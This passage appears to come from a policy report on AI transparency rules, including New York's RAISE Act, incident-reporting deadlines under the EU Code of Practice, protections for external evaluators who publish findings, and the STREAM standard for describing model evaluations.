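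New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law, but it shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The federal government opposes both state laws, and an executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

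Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model, normally before release, and publish a summary if that is needed to assess or reduce the risks. If their model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, they must send a first report within five days of learning of its involvement. Deadlines for other incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for certain other serious harms. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act duties that the Code helps companies meet.

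Anthropic identified the three incidents on 24 July and told the public on 30 July. If the Code's rule covers break-ins during testing, a report on these incidents would have been due by 29 July. That deadline would have left no time for the experiments that changed Anthropic's explanation, but a first report can establish that something happened and leave the explanation to a later one.

The Code also limits a developer's control over publication. Signatories agree to give some outside evaluators free access to a model after its release. They may not retaliate against these evaluators for publishing their findings if the evaluators follow certain rules. A signatory generally can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (six weeks) after it learns of the findings, except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. Six weeks is longer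 than METR's first review of Opus 4.6 took to appear, but a fixed limit stops a developer from holding back a report indefinitely. It is unclear whether this protection covers evaluators who work before release, or inside a company under a separate contract.

### What a complete report contains

Transparency laws specify little about how to describe a test. STREAM, a voluntary standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, provides that guidance for chemical and biological evaluations. METR contributed to both STREAM and AEF-1, according to its *Careers* page.

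STREAM asks developers to explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they graded answers, which version of the model they tested and how that version differs from the released one. It also asks for the uncertainty in the scores and details of any human comparison group. Most of this would take a few pages and reveal no hazardous information.

Its requirements for interpreting results are less common and at least as useful. Developers should state what result would have changed their conclusion, how long their staff had to interpret the findings, and whether anyone inside the company disagreed. If Anthropic had met the last requirement in its report on Opus 4.6's ability to automate research, readers would have expected to see that five of the 16 staff it surveyed first gave more worrying answers.

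STREAM lists what a report should contain, so an outsider can notice when one omits the tested version or the number of runs, even if a contract prevents the evaluator from pointing out the gap. But STREAM can't make anyone publish on time, and a developer can follow it closely while redacting the most important result.
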